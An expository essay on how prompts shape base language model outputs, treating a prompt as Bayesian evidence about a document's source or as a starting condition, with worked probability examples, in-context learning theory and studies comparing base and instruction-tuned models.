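# Prompts to base language models as evidence and starting conditions rather than instructions

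## What a base model is and what a prompt does to it

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict what comes next in a text. It learns from ordinary documents such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and its training does not reward it for being helpful. A prompt is the text that someone supplies before the model starts generating, and the continuation is the text that the model adds after it.

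Researchers and hobbyists who worked with base models came to think that a prompt changes what the model writes because it is evidence about what kind of text is under way, and because the rest of the text has to follow from it. Most people meet language models as assistants and think of a prompt as a request, but on this view prompting a base model means writing an opening whose likely continuation is the text one wants. For example, someone who wants a recipe for lentil soup types a title, a line about how many people it serves and the word "Ingredients", and lets the model continue.

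### Tokens, training and sampling

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may take several. Punctuation and line breaks are also turned into tokens. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium that announced a base model named Prelude 9B on December 2, 2026, built a tokenizer with 262,144 entries. It averaged 2.12 tokens per word on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026).

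Training compares the model's prediction at every position in a document with the token that actually follows. In the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon", the model has to predict "ferry" from "The", then "leaves" from "The ferry", and so on. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the correct label is "simply the token that came next in the original source", as Reynolds and McDonell (2021) observe in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*.

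The forecast is a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right token. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 3 bits if it was one eighth, and zero if it was 1. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss. Prelude's training covered about ten trillion tokens.

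Under this penalty, the best forecast matches the frequencies in the training text. If three in ten documents with a given beginning continue one way and seven in ten continue another, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 give a lower average penalty than certainty about the more common continuation. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a well-trained base model gives a popular mistake a high probability after an opening that the mistake usually follows.

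A base model predicts one token at a time, so generating a longer text takes a loop. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and a separate, simple program samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it reaches a length limit or draws a special token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those values at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperatures close to zero the program picks the most likely token almost every time.

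The generation loop handles tokens that a person typed and tokens that the model just produced in the same way, as the text so far. A prompt sets a probability for each possible continuation. Ten runs from the same prompt may give ten different texts, because each run builds on the tokens that were randomly sampled early in it.

### From base model to assistant

A post-trained model, such as an assistant, is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions, converse, or earn rewards by reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Three stages produce the base model: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and training on long documents for another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model.

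Post-training starts from the base model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones, such as those a program can verify. One resulting assistant, Olmo 3 Instruct, answers directly, while another, Olmo 3 Think, first writes a long reasoning trace. For the larger Think model, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

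Mid-training blurs the border between the two kinds of model. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, reportedly, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a stage between pretraining and post-training that strengthens chosen abilities such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. Here, mid-training means a late stage of training that keeps the next-token method but uses a smaller, selected mix of text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions with responses in their mix, along with reasoning traces and multiple-choice questions that a language model had generated from Reddit threads.

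A model that has been through such a stage has seen many documents in which a request is followed by compliance, and it may carry out a request only because such documents continue that way. Most "base" releases now contain some instruction data, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, an announcement from early 2026. The company released its own 400-billion-parameter model in three versions: TrueBase, a snapshot after ten trillion tokens without any instruction data; Base, which completed the full seventeen trillion; and Preview, with light post-training. When someone reports that a base model followed an instruction, it matters a good deal whether the model was of the TrueBase or the Base kind.

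More than eight trillion of Trinity's seventeen trillion training tokens were also synthetic, mostly other text that a machine had rephrased. So a base model may well have picked up its writing habits from another language model.

Users of an assistant do not see the exact text that the model continues. The chat software puts each message between fixed markers, which together are called the chat template. One marker opens the user's turn, one closes it, and another opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts to generate. Most of the markers are special tokens, which are reserved entries in the vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says these tokens "carry structural meaning rather than linguistic content". Mechanically, a conversation with an assistant is still one long document, formatted as a transcript, and the model still supplies the next tokens.

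Developers disagree about when to introduce these markers in training. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained on them in mid-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) also uses transcripts with a chat template at that stage, and the loss covers the user's turns as well as the assistant's, so the model learns to write both. Ettinger and colleagues did not introduce the markers until post-training. In their trials, models trained on them earlier kept writing them into ordinary answers, as one would expect of a program that continues documents in the style of its training data.

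### Three readings of one prompt

Suppose that someone gives a base model the line "List three uses for a brick."

The instruction view treats a prompt as a message: the model understands what the writer wants and either does it or fails to. On this view, the way to improve a poor result is to explain the task better.

On the evidence view, the line is a clue to its source, meaning the hidden facts that could have produced the text: the type of document, its author, its purpose and its circumstances. Psychologists use questions about bricks to test creativity, so the line could come from a questionnaire, and the next line might well be "List three uses for a paperclip." It could also come from a worksheet with model answers, or from a forum thread with a joke reply. Each source makes some continuations likely and others unlikely, and the model's output reflects all the sources in proportion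 to how probable the prompt makes them. Probability theory can state this calculation exactly. The remedy for a poor result is to add text that makes the worksheet more probable than the questionnaire. A heading such as "Sample answers" might help more than a politer or more detailed request.

The third reading treats the line as a starting condition, without reference to sources. Its tokens put the network into a state that gives probabilities for the next token, and generation continues from whichever token is drawn. If the output begins with "1", a list of uses will probably follow, but if it begins with a line break and the word "List", more questions probably will.

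The evidence view and the starting-condition view usually predict the same output. Given the opening of a questionnaire, a model trained on questionnaires will continue it, and it makes little practical difference whether one describes this as inferring the kind of document or as continuing from a starting point. The views can differ when an input changes the output without giving much evidence about its source. A word repeated forty times is little evidence of who wrote it or why, yet it may send a model into a loop. Researchers can also feed a model trained vectors that correspond to no words, and these change what it generates too. Even in ordinary sampling, the random draw that produced "1" carried no information about where the line about bricks came from, but the "1" affects everything after it just as if a person had typed it.

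The starting-condition view is hard to deny because it comes close to describing the sampling loop, but for the same reason it predicts little. The evidence view makes predictions that could turn out false. If it is right, two clues that give equally strong evidence about the text's source should have about equal effects, whatever their wording, and a string that gives no evidence about the source should have almost no effect.

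On the evidence view, base models sometimes do what a prompt asks because in some kinds of text, a request is followed by compliance. Instruction data in mid-training makes such texts more common.

### Where the view came from

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in the summer of 2020. It was a base model with no instruction training, and people had to find out by trial how to get anything useful from it. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Reynolds and McDonell credit with the most comprehensive survey of the model's abilities, suggested a working rule of imagining that a human had already written the desired text and asking how its first few sentences would sound. Arram Sabeti, another early user, wrote in a blog post titled *GPT-3* that because the model only predicts what is likely to come after the text it gets, a failed test "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

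Reynolds and McDonell argue for this practice. Because training approximates how humans write, they reason, one should look for prompts that a human would complete in the desired way. They add that the model's probabilities cover the ways any person could continue a prompt, not just how one particular person would. An ambiguous prompt therefore gets continuations typical of different writers, and a good prompt has to be inconsistent with the unwanted continuations as well as consistent with the wanted one. They worked mainly with GPT-3 and expected what they learned to apply to other models of the same type.

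In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus introduced terms for this view. Janus called the model a simulator, a rule that carries a text forward step by step, much as the laws of physics carry a physical situation forward, and called the characters and scenes in the text simulacra. Simulacra can have goals or be ignorant without the rule itself having those properties. For example, when a character in a generated story gets a sum wrong, the model may still be able to compute it correctly. The idea that a prompt is a starting condition comes mainly from this picture.

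*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the inference from the author of a text to the world. It compares a training corpus to camera footage, because the corpus shows the world only through the procedure that collected, filtered and tokenized the text. Prompting a model means supposing that certain tokens appeared in the footage, and the model's task is to infer the circumstances most likely to have put them there. A prompt can therefore supply an observation but never a fact about the world. For example, the words "New York Times" above an article are a weaker condition than the article having actually appeared on the newspaper's website. Hubinger and colleagues call this account only a plausible description of current models, and the first rival hypothesis they list is "a loose collection of heuristics".

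### Base models in 2026

Most users now deal only with assistants, but developers still release base models and researchers still study them. Ai2 released five small base models two days before OpenEuroLLM announced Prelude. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents them as a way to study modern language models with modest computing resources, in the tradition of Pythia, a set of base models from 2023 that researchers used to study how models memorize text and acquire new abilities. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses saved states of the Olmo 3 base models, from before the first training step to the end of pretraining.

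The other reason is that every assistant began as a base model. Post-training starts with a network that can already continue a questionnaire, a quarrel or a legal brief. According to one recent account, the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters that the base model could already write. Researchers need both versions to see what post-training changed, but developers do not always provide them. For example, Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own, has no public base version.

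## How a prompt changes which kinds of text are probable

If we view the prompt as evidence, a base model's output is a weighted average over the prompt's possible sources, and its exact form follows from elementary probability.

### The mixture formula

The notation p(A | B) means the probability of A among the cases where B holds. Suppose that circumstances determined the source of each training document, and the source then produced the text. The documents are not labeled with their sources, so the source is a hidden variable.

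Take all the documents that begin with a certain prompt and sort them by source. One source accounts for a share p(source | prompt) of them. Within that group, a share p(continuation | source, prompt) goes on in the way one is interested in. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of documents that have both this source and this continuation. Every document has exactly one source, so adding up the products for all the sources gives the overall chance of the continuation:

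p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(continuation | source, prompt) × p(source | prompt)

The sign Σ stands for the sum over sources. The last factor, p(source | prompt), is the posterior, and Bayes' rule says how to get it. One can work out the probability that a document has a certain source and also begins with the prompt in two ways: as p(source | prompt) × p(prompt), or as p(prompt | source) × p(source). The results must be equal, and dividing both by p(prompt) gives

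p(source | prompt) = p(prompt | source) × p(source) ÷ p(prompt)

Here p(source) is the prior, the share of all text that comes from the source, and p(prompt | source) is the likelihood, how often the source produces this opening. Because the divisor p(prompt) is the same for every source, one can ignore it, multiply prior by likelihood for each source, and rescale the products to add up to one.

A kind of text can be the most probable continuation because it fits the prompt well or because it is common in the training data. If the training data has a hundred times as much forum text as textbook text, an opening that fits both equally well will nearly always continue as a forum post.

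### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the prompt "Explain gravity to a six-year-old." occurs in 10,000 training documents (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 7,000 are worksheets, where the next line is usually another task, 2,500 are pages where an answer follows each question, and 500 are chat transcripts. Given the prompt, the posterior probabilities of these three kinds of document are then 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

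An answer comes next in 5% of the worksheets, 90% of the answered question pages and 95% of the transcripts. The mixture formula gives:

- worksheet: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035
- answered question page: 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225
- chat transcript: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

The sum is 0.3075, so the model answers about 31% of the time. It could write a good answer in each of those documents, but it usually writes another worksheet task.

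If we add a second line, "Answer:", to the prompt, the old posteriors serve as the new priors. This line comes next in 2% of worksheets, 50% of question pages and 10% of transcripts. When it does, an answer follows in half of the worksheets (the rest leave a blank for the pupil) and in 98% of the other documents.

| Source | Share before | Chance of "Answer:" | Product | Share after | Chance of an answer | Contribution |
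|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.0972 | 0.50 | 0.0486 |
| Answered question page | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.8681 | 0.98 | 0.8507 |
| Chat transcript | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0347 | 0.98 | 0.0340 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.144 | 1.0000 | | 0.9333 |

Each "share after" is the product divided by 0.144. The chance of an answer rises from about 0.31 to about 0.93. Counting documents gives the same result, since 1,440 of the 10,000 contain both lines and 1,344 of those continue with an answer.

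The extra line made the question page far more probable than the worksheet, and it made an answer more likely within each kind of document. Even someone certain that the page was a worksheet would expect an answer more often after the word "Answer:". If only the shares of the two documents had changed, the total chance of an answer would have been 0.82, and if only the answer chances within each had changed, it would have been 0.64.

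The formula holds for any probability distribution, however we divide the documents. If we grouped worksheets and question pages together as "school material", the group would have a share of 0.95 and an answer chance of about 0.27, and the total would still be 0.3075. So the formula alone is no evidence that a network contains anything like a list of sources. The evidence view becomes empirical when it includes the claim that some natural division, such as by document type or author, predicts what a model does with new prompts.

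### Likelihood ratios and log odds

Dividing one source's posterior by another's cancels p(prompt), so the new odds between the two sources are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Before the second line, the odds of a question page against a worksheet were 0.25 to 0.70, or about 0.36. The likelihood ratio of "Answer:" is 0.50 ÷ 0.02 = 25, so the new odds are about 8.9.

The line "Answer:" favors question pages over worksheets because worksheets rarely continue that way, even though only half of question pages do. A line such as "Please be clear", if equally common in all three kinds of document, would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave their shares unchanged. The likelihood ratio explains Reynolds and McDonell's advice to make a prompt inconsistent with unwanted continuations. Cleo Nardo gives similar advice in the March 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*.

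Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In bits (base 2), the log odds of the question page start at about −1.5, "Answer:" adds about 4.6, and the total is a little over 3. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the evidence in a prompt is a sum with one term per token. Most terms are close to zero because most words are about equally likely from any source that fits the text so far. A single line that is much more likely from one source than from others can outweigh a page of neutral text. A second copy of that line usually adds much less than the first, since any source that has produced a line once is more likely to produce it again.

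### What sampled tokens do to the posterior

The generation loop adds each sampled token to the text, and the formula then applies to the longer text. Suppose someone has typed only the first line about gravity and the model starts to write. With probability 0.3075 it writes an answer. The worksheet's share then drops from 0.70 to 0.035 ÷ 0.3075, or about 0.11, and the question page's share rises to 0.73. If it writes something else, probably another task, the worksheet's share rises to 0.96. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore have very different shares at this point, and most of what each one writes next will increase whichever share is already largest.

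In terms of the mixture formula, the starting-condition view means that a word sampled by chance early on can settle which document is being written. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a". If the next word is "hotel", a very different story follows than if it is "spaceship". The paper also considers less obvious forks. If "in a" led to a summer vacation and "in the" to science fiction, that would suggest that the model was settling the outcome token by token rather than planning an ending.

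In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) worked out when such a choice happens quickly. They imagine a model that writes stories about cats or dogs. If you delete the last few words of a finished cat story and let the model rewrite them, the story will still be about a cat. If you delete enough to remove the first mention of the cat, the new version may be about a dog. They call the stretch of text where the outcome changes a critical window.

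Their theorem concerns a small group of texts inside a larger one, such as the correct solutions among all the attempts at a math problem. If the part left after the cut makes it nearly certain that the text belongs to the larger group but gives almost no evidence about whether it belongs to the smaller one, the rewritten texts will be distributed almost exactly like the larger group. The proof uses the distribution that the model actually samples from, so the result holds however well the model learned its training data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a window exists, because two kinds of text can diverge so gradually that no cut meets both conditions.

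Li and colleagues also calculate how long a window lasts in a toy model of problem solving. A strong solver takes each step in the right direction with probability 0.5 + Δ, and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The number of steps needed to tell which solver wrote the text grows as 1/Δ², regardless of the length of the whole solution, so halving Δ makes the window four times as long. Sources that differ in nearly every word can be told apart almost immediately, but two careful writers with slightly different opinions may remain hard to distinguish for pages.

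Each run settles on one source, but sampling leaves each source's share unchanged on average. In the gravity example, the worksheet's share becomes 0.114 with probability 0.3075 and 0.960 with probability 0.6925. The probability-weighted average is 0.70, its starting value, so over many runs about 70% will turn out to be worksheets. The average share stays the same for any model that samples from the exact mixture at a temperature of 1.

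That limits an argument in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. A prompt sets up a character who claims to hate croissants and who may be sincere or pretending. A pretender can say anything a sincere hater would say, but a sincere hater never praises a croissant. One line of praise therefore eliminates the sincere character, while no line can eliminate the pretender. The essay concludes that the pretender becomes more likely to take over as the conversation gets longer. But every reply without praise is slight evidence of sincerity, and this evidence accumulates. If the pretender starts with a probability of 0.1, at most one run in ten can ever reach the line of praise. For the pretender to take over more often than that, the model has to depart from the exact mixture. For example, the early part of a long conversation might drop out of the model's input, along with the evidence it contained.

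A low temperature is one such departure, because it gives the most probable source more than its share of the outputs. Suppose, to simplify, that a single token decides whether the model answers in the gravity example. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of an answer falls from 31% to about 16%, and at temperatures close to zero the model never answers.

### Documents with hidden concepts

If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Hardly any real text reads like this list. A biography that has just mentioned a nationality goes on to an occupation, not to another person's name. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the mixture formula to explain how a model that has only learned to continue documents can still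 pick up a task from such a list, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

A simple process stands in for real text. For each training document, it first picks a hidden concept at random, which plays the part of the source. Each concept defines a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves through hidden states and emits a token at each one. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the concept is the table of probabilities for moving between them.

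A prompt comes from a different process, which uses a single concept, θ*, to generate short examples independently. Each example has k tokens, the last of which is the answer, and is followed by a separator such as a line break. The prompt ends with a new example that is missing its answer.

The abrupt jumps between examples make such a prompt improbable under every concept. But Bayes' rule only compares the concepts with each other, so even an extremely improbable text can be strong evidence for one of them. The jumps are a problem only when they are more probable under a wrong concept than under the right one.

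For a wrong concept θ and a prompt with n examples, Xie and colleagues define

r(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(prompt | θ) ÷ p(prompt | θ*) ]

Here r(θ) is the log likelihood ratio from before, averaged over the examples. The odds of θ against θ* are the prior odds times e to the power of n × r(θ). If r(θ) settles at a negative number as the prompt gets longer, these odds shrink exponentially. When r(θ) is −0.5, ten examples multiply the odds by about 0.007 and twenty by about 0.00005. If this happens for every wrong concept, only the θ* term is left in the sum, and the model predicts as if the concept had been given from the start.

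The proof therefore needs a condition that makes r(θ) negative. The signal is the average log likelihood ratio per token in favor of θ*, summed over the k tokens of an example. The noise is an upper limit on how much the start of an example and the separator can favor a wrong concept. If the signal is larger than the noise for every wrong concept, the right concept becomes the most probable given enough examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token supplies 0.5 and the noise limit is 3. Examples of five tokens supply only 2.5, which is too little for the proof. Examples of ten tokens supply 5, a net gain of at least 2 per example, so after five of them the odds of the wrong concept have shrunk by a factor of about 22,000.

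Xie and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under θ* as the number of examples grows without limit. No other prediction method could then make fewer errors. The condition is sufficient for this result but not necessary. Under further assumptions, they show that when concepts are too similar to separate, the extra error is limited and falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, because such concepts also give similar answers.

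The theorem implies that the questions in the examples and their format are evidence about the concept, along with the pairing of question and answer. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the theory lists all of these as parts of the signal. Longer examples should therefore help, even if the additional text has nothing to do with the answer. Xie and colleagues ran a small check with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of completing short passages. Replacing five short examples with five long ones raised accuracy from 69.8% to 70.7%. Printing the five short examples twice gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. These results match the theory's predictions, though the differences are small.

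### Experiments on an artificial language

To test the theory with real networks, Xie and colleagues generated a dataset called GINC. It has five concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about ten million tokens. The words are meaningless strings of letters. Each hidden state pairs an entity, comparable to a person in a biography, with a property such as nationality, and a fixed table gives the word for each pair. The entity usually stays the same from one word to the next, while the property changes according to the concept's transition table.

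The experiment used transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an older kind that reads text one token at a time and updates a memory. None of the training documents was a list of separate examples, but the prompts were lists of up to 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. Both kinds of network became more accurate when the prompts had more examples and when the examples were longer.

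The ability depended on the training data. When all the documents came from a single concept, adding examples to the prompt did not help, presumably because training had never required the network to infer which concept a document came from. Training on random sequences also failed, even though they contained every possible transition between tokens. The documents had to differ from one another in a way that stayed constant within each document.

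Other results go beyond the theorem. With the smallest vocabulary, 50 words, a transformer with 12 layers reached 81% accuracy on the longest prompts and one with 16 layers reached 85%, although their loss on ordinary documents was the same. An LSTM with a slightly higher loss reached 96%. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In one variant with twelve concepts, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format initially interferes with the network's predictions. That would fit the theory, in which each example adds noise as well as signal, but the theorem covers only the limit of many examples.

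### What the proof assumes about the model

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match those of the training distribution exactly. This may be a fair approximation for common kinds of text. But a list of independent examples is rare in the training data by construction, and a network can give poor probabilities after a rare beginning with almost no increase in its average loss. The two transformers with equal loss but unequal accuracy show that this happens, because they would have given the same answers if both had matched the training distribution exactly.

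Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, object that this assumption hides the connection between training and in-context learning, and call the hidden Markov models restrictive. They derive the same weighted average from a more general process. They also bound the error that a transformer retains after training, and the bound shrinks with more layers and more training data.

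Their result for a perfectly trained model also covers short prompts. The terms in the mixture formula are never negative, so the probability it gives to a series of answers is at least the right concept's prior times the answers' probability under that concept. The model's total log loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor given the concept from the start by at most log(1/prior). For a concept with a prior of 1 in 1,024, the extra loss is at most 10 bits, or 1 bit per example over ten examples and 0.1 bit over a hundred. A rare task thus needs more examples than a common one, but the number grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

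The proof by Xie and colleagues also assumes that the concept behind the prompt is one of those behind the training documents. In GINC, the network failed on prompts from five new concepts, no matter how many examples it got. Real models seem less limited. The Stanford AI Lab post mentions a test in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a task very unlikely to have been in its training data. The post suggests that a concept may consist of several hidden variables, such as one for form and one for meaning, which the model can combine in new ways. This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any task a model learns could then be counted as a combination of familiar parts.

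With real text, nobody knows what the hidden variable is. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this, along with our lack of control over the variable, as a major obstacle to making in-context learning more Bayesian. The theory also doesn't require a network to store priors or multiply likelihoods. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the process amortized inference, in which the network learns the compute-intensive calculation during training and afterwards goes straight from a prompt to roughly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would have given. This is fast on familiar kinds of task, but it carries over whatever assumptions the training mix contained.

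Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that a family of Bayesian predictors can describe what models do after training on a mixture of artificial tasks. Experimenters choose these tasks and know their proportions, so they can calculate the correct posterior and compare the model's predictions with it. For a model trained on the web, they would first have to guess the sources. Tests of whether such models update as Bayes' rule requires have had mixed results.

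## Why a bare command is often continued instead of obeyed

People often carry out a written command somewhere other than the document that contains it. A pupil solves "Calculate the area of the triangle" in an exercise book, and the worksheet continues with the next exercise. The text after a command may therefore be another exercise, a comment from a different reader, more of the request ("no longer than 200 words, by Friday") or the end of the page. A base model learns to give each of these continuations some probability, and a bare command, alone in the prompt, does little to rule any of them out.

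### What GPT-3 wrote after a command

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a post-trained version of it, on the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to the earth. In the published sample, GPT-3 instead wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an explanation close to the evidence view. Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

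The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), includes four more GPT-3 outputs. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate certain behaviors but did not choose among the outputs.

- After a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, also in French.
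- After a question about what the list C does in a piece of code, it wrote four answer options labeled A to D, as in a multiple-choice test. It does answer this question about half the time.
- After "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" it wrote another question about socks, followed by mock-spiritual questions and answers about the flavor of the awakened mind.
- After a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered immediately, but the answer was that pumpkins are strong magnets.

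The first two outputs are good continuations of an exercise list and a test. The third is reasonable too, since a question about why one should eat socks is unlikely to appear on a serious page. The pumpkin output is harder to classify. GPT-3 may have poorly understood what cannonballs do, or it may have been continuing a page of nonsense, and we can't tell which from the output alone. According to the paper, these samples do not fully reflect GPT-3's ability to answer questions, because nobody had prompted it into a "question answering" mode.

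OpenAI also had people compare outputs from the two models. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, so the better prompt closed only part of the gap. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model can hardly have stored more knowledge, so much of its advantage probably came from reliably responding to the request. OpenAI describes the additional training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and points out that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

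### Wrong answers that are not attempts at right ones

When a base model does answer a prompt but gets it wrong, researchers should not assume it was attempting a correct answer, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position*. Training rewards a base model for plausible text, while a reasoning test measures correctness. They compare using such a test to judging a tumor classifier by how well it predicts the patient's gender. If the classifier did worse on older patients, that would not show that tumor classifiers are biased about gender, because nobody trained this one to predict it.

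Chan and colleagues argue that good textbooks contain wrong answers for good reason, so a base model can learn to write them even if developers select high-quality training text, in which questions usually have correct answers. A textbook may print a question, the word "Answer:", a wrong option and then an explanation of the mistake. A base model continuing such a page might write "C. The answer is incorrect because...", and a scoring program that reads only the letter would record a reasoning error.

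A training corpus for the OLMo models contains real passages that demonstrate mistakes. One shows a common mistake with supply and demand, and another shows how someone might reach a wrong solution to a problem in Bayesian inference. Base models have also been seen turning their own answer into part of a new question, which asks whether the answer above is true or false. Adding "answer the question correctly" to the prompt does not rule out such continuations, because a test paper can also contain that sentence.

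These passages show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. If only one question in a thousand is followed by a deliberately wrong answer, such answers explain very few of a model's errors.

### The case study with Ann and Sam

Chan and colleagues also try to show that a base model can reach valid conclusions without regard to logic. The prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," has the valid conclusion "Sam made dinner." If the second sentence is instead "Sam made dinner," the conclusion "Ann had lunch" is invalid, because Sam might have made dinner even if Ann hadn't had lunch. Logicians call this fallacy affirming the consequent.

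Two mechanisms that researchers had already found in language models are enough to produce both conclusions. One picks the name that has appeared only once. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Neither depends on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In the first prompt, Ann appears twice and Sam once, so the output starts with "Sam", and copying adds "made dinner". In the second prompt, the same steps produce "Ann had lunch".

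Chan and colleagues tested 13 open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of activities to make 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 of the invalid form. They sampled at temperature zero and counted how often the output began with the predicted sentence. Most of the models produced it for most prompts of both forms. The exceptions, notably a small Gemma 3 model, had not detected the fallacy either. They tended to write near misses, such as "Sam makes dinner" or "Ann had dinner".

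The outputs fit the proposed mechanism, but the experiment did not check whether those two circuits produced them. A model that represents the rules of logic correctly could also write "Ann had lunch", because the word "Therefore," commits the text to drawing a conclusion. If a real document follows the invalid premises with that word, its author is probably either committing the fallacy or illustrating it for students, and in both cases "Ann had lunch" comes next.

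The case study is therefore good evidence that a fallacy in a base model's output reveals little about the model's ability, but weaker evidence that correct reasoning in base models is "purely incidental" to their training objective. This is because the next tokens in an answer key or a worked proof usually depend on what is correct, so a model that can work this out gets a lower loss than one that can't.

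### Why base models still score well on benchmarks

Base models still get many benchmark questions right, partly because benchmarks rarely use bare commands. Their prompts often contain labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", or a few solved examples, which make an answer much more likely to come next.

Scoring can also hide the problem. Chan and colleagues describe how evaluation programs commonly extract certain tokens or probabilities from the output and ignore the rest. Suppose that after a multiple-choice question, a base model gives a 60% probability to starting another question, 24% to the correct option, B, and 16% to the other three options combined. If its output were sampled freely, the model would answer correctly about a quarter of the time. A program that compares only the four options would still mark the answer correct, because B has the highest probability among them.

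Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested whether models gave a good response to an open-ended instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the version they had fine-tuned on instructions did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, the base models were just as good as the fine-tuned versions at matching responses to instructions.

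When the same base models had to write responses themselves, they nearly always lost to their fine-tuned versions. Hewitt and colleagues compared them using AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two responses is better. Base Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of its comparisons, and base OLMo-7B won 4.7%. The right response was more probable than other responses, but text that wasn't a response at all was even more probable.

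The low win rates somewhat overstate how weak the base models are. Hewitt and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so a good response that started with a slightly less likely token never appeared. They also placed each command between chat markers unfamiliar to the base models, though replacing the markers with meaningless ones did not change their conclusions.

### Does a low score show inability or a poor prompt?

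Suppose a model attempts an answer in a fraction *a* of its runs, and a fraction *c* of these attempts are correct. Ignoring lucky guesses, its score is

score = *a* × *c*

A score of 30% could mean that the model always tries and is right 30% of the time, or that it tries 30% of the time and is always right when it does. Because the fraction of the time it tries, *a*, can't be larger than 1, the fraction of its tries that are right, *c*, is at least as large as the score. A low score therefore sets only a lower limit on ability, whereas a high score requires both fractions to be high. Interpreting a low score requires measuring *a* separately or changing the prompt.

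*The Turking Test* (2020) reports that a large language model failed a series of increasingly simple instructions. The paper considers that a larger model, or one trained on instructional text, might do better, but also that models may have to learn from something beyond text before they can follow instructions at all. Models that learned only from text later came to follow many instructions, which is evidence against that last possibility.

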